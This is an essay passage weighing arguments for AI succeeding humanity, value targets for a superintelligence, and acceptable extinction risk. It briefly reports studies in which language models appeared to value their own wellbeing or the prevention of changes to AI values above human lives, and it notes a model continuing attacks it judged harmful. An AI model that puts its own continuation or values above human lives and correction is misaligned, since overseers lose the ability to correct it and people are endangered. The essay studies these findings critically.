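In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel reports in Vox that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Their attendance shows interest in the subject, but not that their employers share the view. Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. One of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

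Faggella asked the audience whether they wanted to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He said that perhaps we are not the best carrier, and AI could take the flame much further. However, the comparison undermines his argument, because a torch can light another without going out.

Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about what should happen to people. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if nobody survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would, in a sense, live on. That is true in roughly the sense that a woman lives on in her letters, which her family may treasure but which nobody would offer them as a substitute for her while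 she was still alive.

Alexander doubts that a merger is a real alternative. People have never merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops, although a surgeon could have implanted some of these. A brain would need rewiring throughout to keep up with an AI, and might then no longer be the same person's. He also thinks the human part would soon be a burden. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

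### More intelligence, more value?

Greater intelligence does not necessarily mean greater value. A brilliant swindler, for example, is no better than a dull one and usually does more damage. Yet the cosmic story makes succession sound like progress because each stage is more intelligent than the last.

Alexander describes two futures that both contain enormous intelligence, though only the first contains much that anyone could value. In the first, AIs have recognisable hopes, make strange but beautiful art, argue about philosophy and put up monuments to the great robots of the past. They remember humans fondly. In the second, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no art or philosophy, and possibly no experience of any kind.

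The largest uncertainty is whether AIs would be conscious. Alexander says that it would be a great loss, perhaps a total one, if consciousness vanished from the universe. With luck, any system clever enough to outcompete us will be conscious, but it may be that only a few kinds of information processing produce experience and that AI is not among them. He also wonders whether AIs would be separate individuals or more like a hive, and whether they would have music, which may be an accident of how human brains work.

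Verdon and his co-author tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without feeling. They expect evolution to eliminate them because conscious minds would have an advantage, but they don't explain what that advantage would be. Alexander's chess example suggests the opposite. Competition eliminated the grandmaster, the only team member who was certainly conscious, because consciousness was not what won games.

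Faggella's criteria are meant to deal with this problem, since a zombie would not be a worthy successor. But if people accelerate AI and let competition alone decide what comes next, nothing ensures that the winner will meet those criteria. To get a worthy successor, people would have to reject unworthy ones, so they would need to keep some control over AI until they could tell the difference.

### Musk and the biological bootloader

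Musk took humanity's side against Page, but his remarks about our role have changed. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes two early posts. In 2014, he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this was unfortunately more and more probable. In April 2025, he wrote, without expressing regret, that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader". In October 2026, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for such a bootloader.

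Some readers think Musk is coming to accept human replacement. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* read even the 2025 post this way, concluding that Musk had "all but said" that the point of humanity was to create an AI that would supplant it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) read the October post more mildly, saying that Musk now presented what he had once warned about as a possible success but remained concerned about safety.

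Musk's words allow an even milder reading. He may have meant only that this is the best we could hope for if we are a bootloader, without recommending that we be one.

Musk's Tablet interview two months later supports the milder readings. In Huxiu's translation, he expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but doesn't think humans should give way to it. He hopes for a future like the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where powerful AIs look after people and help them thrive. He says people who would prefer an Earth without humans should start with themselves and leave everyone else alone.

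The main reason he gives for keeping humans is practical. He argues that they should remain as a safety net because they have shown that they can survive on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. This is kinder than calling us a bootloader, but it is still a reason to value people for what they do for something else. If machines proved to be perfectly robust, the reason would disappear.

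Musk made a similar argument in October, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that Huxiu also translated. He doubted that humans could keep control of machines a million times more intelligent than themselves. He proposes making AI curious and truthful, so that it will treat human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. Curiosity is some protection, since a curious being would rather study us than destroy us, but studying living things can also involve killing them, as entomologists do with many beetles.

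Musk also has a low opinion of many people's conversation. Joe Wilkins (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees*, quotes him as saying that a "lot of people seem like NPCs", the scripted background characters in video games. Wilkins takes this as proof that Musk sees himself as the hero and everyone else as scenery, but Musk also called these people "definitely human". When the interviewer asked whether people's limited conversation was a reason to welcome a superintelligence with more depth, Musk said only that AI already converses better than most people because it has learned from so much human conversation. He did not draw the successionist conclusion from his low opinion, even when invited to.

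### If the successor really were better

Suppose we had no practical doubts left and knew how to build beings that are conscious, varied, wiser and kinder than we are, and whose pleasures exceed ours as much as ours exceed a mouse's. Preferring ourselves would seem petty. If mice could have stopped larger-brained mammals from evolving, the world would have had no symphonies or cures. The 2022 e/acc post makes a version of this argument, saying that our civilisation would never have arisen if each species had feared its evolutionary offshoots.

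This is a good argument for letting such beings exist, but it doesn't show that humans should give way to them, since beings with richer lives can coexist with others, as humans do with mice. To reach that conclusion, a successionist needs a conflict between the two populations, for instance over resources, and a rule that the one with richer lives should win. Shiller supplies the rule by adding up welfare, but most of the writers discussed in this section never state one.

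Samuel objects in Vox to measuring value from a cosmic vantage point. Value, she says, is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is an effective reply to Sutton, who asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", because the universe doesn't have a point of view. It is less effective against the successors, who would also be valuable to themselves. An aristocrat could have said, too, that the aristocracy was valuable to aristocrats. Samuel shows that humans have standing in the matter, but they would have to weigh it against the standing of others.

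Alexander answers that the basic rights to life, liberty and property come first. In his view, aliens or AIs that wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they supposed, and he would be most willing to accept successors that did not replace us by force. A strict utilitarian would not be convinced, since she could imagine a very wise being that killed to increase total happiness. But for anyone who believes in rights, his answer implies that a being would disqualify itself as a "worthy successor" by taking the world from its inhabitants.

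Such rights protect people from violence but don't guarantee that humanity will survive. In Alexander's happy story, humans either stay on Earth or gradually die out, perhaps because they find robots more attractive than each other. He considers both outcomes basically fine, and he leaves open whether the future should be human. He mainly disputes the accelerationists' confidence that the right sort of successor will emerge by itself. He thinks the AIs he could accept "won't appear by default", and that making a successor we could be proud of would take the same work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate.

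Somebody would also have to decide whether a candidate successor was worthy. If humans decide, they have to assess a mind that is supposed to be wiser than they are, and a clever but unworthy candidate might fool them. If the candidate judges itself, it has an interest in the result. We face a smaller version of this problem whenever we appoint someone who knows more than we do. We manage partly because we can dismiss them later, which would be impossible once a successor had taken humanity's place.

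## What an AI should aim at, on a utilitarian view

If nobody could remove a powerful AI once it was in charge, its makers would have to choose good aims for it beforehand. Three possible aims are prominent in this debate, and each requires a different kind of trust in people.

One possible target is what people would want on reflection, which Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed as the objective of a friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It would then do the same for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes that converge. If a woman asks a taxi driver to rush her to the station for a train he knows has been cancelled, he serves her better by telling her than by driving fast.

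Another target is whatever is morally right, even if humans would not want it. Nick Bostrom calls this *moral rightness* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The mathematician Olle Häggström explains in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that a superintelligence might work out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and adopt it as its own aim.

The remaining target is the greatest total welfare, which utilitarians believe morality requires. A builder who chose this target would assume that utilitarians had already found the moral truth, rather than leave the AI to discover it.

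Each choice of aim involves a judgment about humans at a different point. Coherent extrapolated volition can be a good target even if people behave badly, because under it a thief who wishes he were honest would count as an honest man. But it would be a bad target if we would keep our vices even on reflection. A builder who prefers moral rightness need only think that people might be wrong about morality even after reflection, which is a mild version of the competence verdict. Choosing total welfare requires no opinion of human character, but once an AI has that aim, what happens to us depends on how we compare with other ways of producing welfare.

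An AI's makers might not get to choose its aim. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström considers whether any sufficiently intelligent AI would end up acting morally, whatever aim it started with. This would require that moral truths exist, that intelligent beings can discover them, and that knowing them compels such beings to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls their combination a "tall order". Mythos 5 continued attacks that it separately judged harmful, which is slight evidence against the third claim, though Mythos 5 is far from superintelligent.

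### Pleasure per kilogram

Bostrom asks what would happen if an AI aimed to do what is morally right, and hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be true. On that theory, the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert all the matter it could reach into *hedonium*, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

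Suppose, using invented figures, that a 70-kilogram person produces one unit of pleasure per second and 70 kilograms of hedonium would produce a million. If the person became twice as happy, she would produce two units to the hedonium's million. Becoming a saint as well would not change the comparison unless her goodness made somebody happier. The argument for replacing people therefore depends on hedonium producing more pleasure than they do, and it applies to kind and cruel people alike.

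Bostrom argues that even a simulation of a human brain would be an inefficient source of pleasure, so moving to a computer would not save us. Shiller's artificial novelists would be in danger too, since writing a novel takes energy that could produce pleasure directly. Much of this follows from the assumption that only pleasure counts. A reader commenting in Swedish on Häggström's 2014 post complained that ethical theory becomes a "hopeless soup" whenever philosophers assume that the highest good is a pleasant feeling. Someone who thought that friendship and achievement also made lives go well would not want hedonium, though she might still find human bodies an inefficient way to produce friendship.

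Instead of accepting this fate, Bostrom suggests leaving a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", to humans and other animals, and converting the rest. About a hundred billion galaxies would remain for hedonium, so the preserve would reduce the possible pleasure by a billionth of one per cent. We would still have plenty, since the Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars, more than twelve for each person now alive.

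Häggström objects that the choice of whether to create the preserve affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant. He compares pointing to those galaxies to excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. He imagines that the preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings, where hedonium could have provided for 10^45 even happier ones. For each inhabitant of the preserve, a billion trillion happier beings would never exist. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, he argues, choosing the preserve would be far more immoral than anything anyone has yet done on Earth.

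He is right about what the theory implies, because a utilitarian compares two options by the absolute difference in value between them, not by fractions. But Bostrom already concedes that the preserve would be morally wrong on this theory. He claims only that someone who chose it could still place "great weight on morality" without letting morality override everything else. We do judge generosity partly by the fraction given. A millionaire who gives away 99 per cent of her money is generous, even though the remainder could also have saved lives. But she gives up things she could have enjoyed, whereas people would hardly miss the other hundred billion galaxies.

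A better defence of the compromise is that nobody knows whether hedonistic utilitarianism is true, and the preserve would give both its supporters and its opponents nearly everything they could reasonably ask for. But this defence requires us to treat the theories as parties to a bargain. If we instead multiplied each theory's stakes by the probability that it was true, even a 1 per cent chance of hedonistic utilitarianism would mean an expected loss of 10^43 happy beings, and we would have to give up the preserve.

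Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but admits that he doesn't know what he would do if the decision were his. He also describes a bleaker case, in which the AI discovers that every possible sentient life, human or not, contains more suffering than pleasure. The best achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate all sentient beings. Häggström says he is mostly happy himself, but wonders whether evolution has deluded us about how happy we are.

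### Animals and the case against human wishes

David Cooper thinks people's treatment of animals is enough to condemn our collective character. That treatment also gives a different reason to distrust human wishes. An AI that faithfully did what most people want today would keep factory farms running, perhaps more efficiently. How people treat each other raises the same worry. An AI built in 1800 to serve landowners' wishes might have protected slavery.

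Researchers have begun to test whether language models treat animals the same way people do. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that most of the models tested gave less speciesist answers than people did on a standard questionnaire. But when the researchers described a sinking boat and asked whom to save, all the models preferred humans to dogs and pigs more strongly than adults or children did. They nearly always chose one human over several animals. The researchers point out that this choice is not necessarily speciesist, since a person may have more to lose by dying than a pig does. Even so, the two results show that a model, like many people who love animals and eat them, can profess concern for animals without giving them much weight in a hard choice.

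Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition can reply that they propose to serve the wishes we would have on reflection, not our present ones. Some people who eat cheap pork would stop if they spent a day on the farm that produced it. But others know how farms treat pigs and eat pork anyway, and reflection might not change them. The process also extrapolates only human wishes, so pigs would gain protection only if humans, on reflection, wanted to protect them.

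Having an AI maximize total pleasure instead of fulfilling human wishes would be a poor way to protect animals, because a world converted into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) would contain neither pigs nor people. It would be better to keep human wishes as the target and add firm protections for animals. People can support this because they object to certain human practices, without having a low opinion of humanity.

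### Utilitarians at AI companies

Hedonium is a practical concern only if some of the people who build AI are utilitarians. Dan Hendrycks argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that many of them are, and that their beliefs endanger humanity. Utilitarians favour no species, so if AIs could feel more pleasure per watt than humans and exist in far greater numbers, a utilitarian would have reason to give them everything. Such AIs would be real versions of the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that turns resources into pleasure so well that, on a utilitarian view, everyone else should starve for its sake. Philosophers use the example to criticise utilitarianism.

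Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the utilitarians at these companies would endorse human extinction. He expects many to prefer a compromise like the one he finds in a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in which AIs with an enormous capacity for welfare receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though if the resources were Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies, it would contain ten million of them. But he fears that no one could control the outcome so precisely. He thinks some utilitarians would gamble with human survival if they had to choose between guaranteeing it and keeping open the chance of vast AI happiness.

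His evidence that such views are common is mixed. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, and they don't show how many of the 10 per cent are utilitarians, since someone can expect morally superior machines for other reasons, as Dietrich does.

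The rest of the evidence concerns individuals' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was once married to William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. This supports the claim that people close to effective altruism hold influential posts, but a marriage is weak evidence that someone holds a moral theory, and even weaker evidence that they would risk extinction for it.

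The person who started the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommended the essay as well informed but rejected its conclusions. One commenter pointed out that effective altruists are "almost obsessively" worried about human extinction, and that utilitarians could have their own reasons to keep humans in control, for instance because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. Another argued that anyone who wants a universe of happy AIs still has to solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals and not welfare. Someone replied that a misaligned AI might still be very good at making itself happy. That is possible, but a utilitarian would be foolish to count on it.

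A more philosophical complaint in the thread was that Hendrycks assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. The comparison is a fair warning, because humans judging whether humans should survive have as much at stake as slave owners did in judging slavery.

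But rejecting a theory because of what it implies is a normal part of ethics, and Shiller invites readers to consider doing so with his own argument. The slaves were also real people whom their owners were wronging, and freeing them killed nobody, whereas the happy AIs don't exist yet and making room for them might kill everyone. So one can trust the judgement that killing everyone would be wrong without trusting every judgement that suits the person making it. Hendrycks's case would be stronger if he explained this, since the AI Frontiers essay relies heavily on how appalling most people find the conclusion.

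As an alternative, Hendrycks recommends eigenism, his theory that each being's welfare should be weighted by its connection to us. Commenters worried that it could justify favouring one's own sex or race, but he denies that it supports racism. One commenter objected that, according to a table in the paper on eigenism, a family dog has about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. If that reading is correct, eigenism conflicts with common sense at least as much as utilitarianism does, though it does not imply that humans should go extinct.

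Eigenism also has a problem as a value target, because an AI's closest connections might be to copies of itself. The AI's makers would have to tell it to weigh welfare from humanity's point of view rather than its own, and they would still have to decide what that point of view is, given that people have such different connections.

### What language models prefer

Models may acquire values in training that nobody chose for them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure such values in 23 language models. They drew pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and told each model to pick one, answering only "A" or "B". In one example, the choice was between saving OpenAI's model weights from permanent deletion and saving a child from terminal illness. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because models sometimes favour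 whichever option comes first.

They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the values that best predicted the answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better this formula fitted its answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

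The researchers compared lives by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N people from each group. By this measure, GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The researchers also compared wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans.

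These ratios are less reliable than they seem, because the same difference in b produces a more extreme ratio when the model is less sensitive to the number of people saved. The
parameter a measures that sensitivity. Suppose that two groups both have an a of 1, and that their values of b differ by 2.3. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten lives in one group match one life in the other. If a were 0.5 for both groups, the same difference in b would produce a ratio of about a hundred to one.

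*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenged the results by giving GPT-4o a way to decline. When the scale included a neutral option, the model chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When the researchers removed that option, a ranking of nationalities returned. This shows that a forced choice may reveal very little about what the model would do with other options. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, because a biased person might also choose the neutral answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

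Another critic reran the experiment, stating in each option who would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6:1 to less than 2:1. The critic also found that the smaller GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" much less when the prompt described "you" as an AI assistant. Some of GPT-4o's apparent selfishness may therefore come from treating "you" as a human.

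The remedy that Mazeika and colleagues tested is itself a choice of value target. They retrained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. They used another language model to simulate six citizens for each question, based on profiles from the US census, so the small model learned what a machine predicted people would want. Coherent extrapolated volition would also depend on a machine's predictions, but these would be much harder to check because they would concern people wiser than any who exist.

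Newer studies give more reason for caution. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. The exchange rates changed much more, and for the typical pair of outcomes the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The study also compared preventing changes to an AI's values with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the changes higher for six regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Anyone who tested it in only one setting could have concluded, depending on the setting, that it put AI interests above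 human lives or that it never did.

The format of the question also affects the preferences measured in AI models. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the specific combination of model, format and outcome, so only 12.4 per cent would remain if the format changed.

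Models don't always rank values consistently either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices between seven moral principles formed a stable order. Only GPT-5.2 came close, and even it failed on some sets of cases. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses a version of the 2025 method to measure how newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, rank prominent people, companies and countries. Those rankings can't show whether the models would put an AI's interests above a human life.

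A utilitarian also needs to know what, if anything, these systems feel, which is harder still. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines work in which Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them "more happy / less sad", and also asked them to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, so each accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. Williams argues that existing tests don't adequately distinguish pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. A model playing a character, like an actor playing Hamlet, could say which of two scenes made the character unhappier without feeling unhappy itself.

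An AI that aimed to maximise pleasure would need a much better way to detect it. Otherwise, it might fill a hundred billion galaxies with systems that reported bliss without feeling anything.

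## How much risk of extinction is acceptable

Even if developers choose a good aim for an AI, they may fail to give it that aim, so anyone who builds a very powerful AI risks everybody's lives. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on how bad human extinction would be, which in turn depends on how much people are worth.

### A formula for the threshold

The simple limit on acceptable risk, B/(B + L), weighs the gain B if advanced AI goes well against the loss L if AI replaces humanity. Counting the value of the successors, S, reduces the loss to L − S. If p is the chance of replacement, going ahead has a positive expected value when

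(1 − p)B > p(L − S),

so the highest acceptable risk is

p* = B / (B + L − S).

| Assumption | B | L | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successors have no value | 10 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| The successors make up for most of the loss | 10 | 100 | 90 | 50% |
| Losing humanity matters less | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20% |

Someone who sets S at 90 may think highly of machines without thinking poorly of people, but they assume that a machine's good life can make up for a human's death. If S equals L, no risk is too high. If S is greater than L, replacement is a gain in itself, which is the comparative verdict. A utilitarian who expected the successors to be hedonium would accept that verdict.

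Someone might cut L to 40 because they hold the welfare verdict, that human lives go badly, or because they hold the moral verdict and subtract the harm people do to animals. But they might also cut L because they count only the deaths of living people, or because they expect humanity to die out soon anyway. So we can't infer a person's opinion of humanity from the risk they would accept.

A higher opinion of humanity does not always lower the threshold either. Suppose B consists of benefits to humans, and someone decides that human welfare is worth twice as much as they had thought. B and L both double, so if S is zero, the threshold is 20/220, which is still 9 per cent. If S stays at 90, however, the threshold falls from 50 to 15 per cent. The threshold depends on how humans compare with their successors, and on how good human lives are now compared with how good AI could make them.

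The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which can be the better choice even when the risk is below the threshold. Suppose the risk today is 8 per cent, just under the limit in the first row. Going ahead is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 2 per cent but reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.8.

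The formula is also hard to apply because nobody knows p or S. If S is equally likely to be 0 or 90, the correct value to use is the average, 45, which gives a threshold of 15 per cent. The formula also treats humanity as one person risking their own life, so it doesn't account for consent or anyone's right to refuse.

### Astronomical waste

The argument for accepting hardly any risk starts from a very large L. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, each second would prevent about 10^29.

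Bostrom nonetheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste no more than about 1 per cent of the available time, whereas extinction would waste all of it. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

If humanity could use the stars for a billion years (L), and going ahead now would let it start ten years sooner (B), the formula puts the most extra risk worth taking at about one in a hundred million. This extreme caution comes from a high estimate of the future's potential value. Bostrom assumes only that future lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think current lives are.

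Bostrom's argument concerns all "Earth-originating intelligent life", so the disaster he fears might not occur if machines killed us and then flourished in space.

### Would the successors make up for the loss?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, uses this gap to challenge effective altruists who want to delay AI. They often argue that human extinction would destroy an astronomically valuable future, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. Barnett accepts this argument for an asteroid, where S is zero because nothing would be left behind. But AIs that took over could build a civilisation of their own, so S may not be zero for AI.

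Utilitarians who want to treat the two cases alike would have to show that an AI civilisation would contain little of value, perhaps because AIs would feel nothing. Barnett thinks they have rarely tried, and that many effective altruists expect AIs to be conscious. He concludes that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species, and calls that preference speciesist.

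He doesn't have a low opinion of people. He says the deaths of eight billion people would be horrifying and that he doesn't want AI to replace anyone by force. He also argues that delay would harm the living, because advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing. In his view, someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent has good personal reasons to want faster progress. He thinks supporters of a pause undervalue living people, since some of them would accept billions of early deaths to protect people who may never exist.

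Barnett combines two arguments, and one of his critics objected that they are easy to confuse. The argument from medicine raises B, and it would work even if AIs had no moral worth. The argument from an AI civilisation raises S. It makes killing everyone seem less bad because AIs would be happy afterwards, and a person could find it monstrous while accepting the argument from medicine.

The argument about S also needs a stronger premise than it first appears to. Suppose an AI civilisation would be 99 per cent as valuable as the future it replaced. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would then save a ten-thousandth of the future's value. If that future would last a billion years, this is equivalent to 100,000 years, so a patient utilitarian should still accept a very long delay. To avoid this conclusion, Barnett must assume that the AI civilisation would be about as good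 as the alternative, or better. The alternative could also include happy AIs, since people who delay AI can still build it later.

Barnett replies that we know almost nothing about what AIs would be like, so they might be worth much more than humans or much less, and without evidence we shouldn't favour either view. His critics answer that AIs probably won't care about the things we care about. Even if Barnett is right about our ignorance, that ignorance seems a good reason to find out more before doing something irreversible.

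The charge of speciesism is weaker, because people can object to being killed and replaced without thinking themselves superior, as Scott Alexander's example of the English colonists showed. Barnett also compares a takeover to the way each generation replaces the last, but children don't usually kill their parents, and most parents wanted their children.

### The interests of people now alive

The acceptable level of risk is very different if possible future people are given no weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for them either. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

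His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. In the formula, B is 1,360, L is 40 and S is zero, so launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

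None of this requires a low opinion of humanity. The limit is high because Bostrom places great value on longer lives for living people and because L includes only their remaining years. This is the equivalence view of extinction, on which humanity's absence would be no further loss. If we add a loss for later generations equivalent to 10,000 years of life per living person, the limit falls from 97 to 12 per cent.

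The paper shocked some readers who knew Bostrom for his warnings about extinction, including Häggström, who described his reaction in *Full speed ahead!* But Bostrom's 2003 paper had already said that a utilitarian who cared only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 97 per cent if waiting would help. In his timing model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 per cent a year before the launch and m₁ of 0.07 per cent afterwards, while safety research reduces the risk at a rate r. Rearranging his equation shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

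(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. Another year of research would remove about two more percentage points of risk, but about 2 per cent of people, who would have survived the launch, would die that year. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the launch comes when the risk is about 3 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, the wait is 9.4 years in the first case and 3.9 years in the second.

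In Bostrom's model, deploying AI can be the best choice even when waiting would make it safer and there is nearly a one-in-five chance that it kills everyone. The best wait tends to be longer if people care less about the distant future, or if extra years matter less to someone who already has centuries to live. In his more detailed models, it tends to be best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could learn most by studying the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into military or secret projects, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

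Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept higher risks. This fits Bostrom's results. Humanity can wait a century for safer AI, but the people now working on it would not live to see it.

The average also hides a conflict between a sick man of 90, who has little to lose from an early launch, and a healthy child, who could wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom recognises this and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. A more serious difficulty arises from his footnote saying that we could read the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years, so the launch would be justified under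 the simplest model. Giving extra years less weight would rule out some such exchanges, but a right not to be killed would rule out all of them.

Living people also care about more than how long they themselves live. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected to combining a focus on existing people with a crude view of their welfare. Many existing people want their children to survive and humanity to continue. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and friends, but only for those already alive, and he thinks the preferences of old and young roughly cancel out. He told critics that he would not endorse the paper's stance all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view.

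### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Whether most people share that stance is partly an empirical question. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested it with a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit. Respondents ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who gave the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

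Someone who only counts deaths should choose the first difference, which is four times as large, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They asked 1,251 British and 855 American respondents in total, and gave different groups different versions of the question.

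| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Among Oxford students, the share was 37 per cent in the basic version and 77 per cent in the utopian one. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, it was 86 per cent even in the basic version, though only 28 of them answered the question.

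These results don't suggest that the public thinks little of humanity. In a separate American sample, 78 per cent said extinction would be bad. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the victims, which would explain why more respondents found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. The results for sterilisation also fit this explanation, but in the American sample the difference from the basic version was not statistically significant.

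People also considered extinction worse the better they expected the future to be, with a correlation of 0.51. This should be awkward for supporters of faster AI, because Bostrom's case for speed promises a wonderful future, and most respondents found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers told them to expect one. If humanity could still reach that future after a delay, the promise raises L as well as B. The result also counts against a participant in the LessWrong discussion who cited the 2019 study as evidence that most people are not greatly concerned about the distant future.

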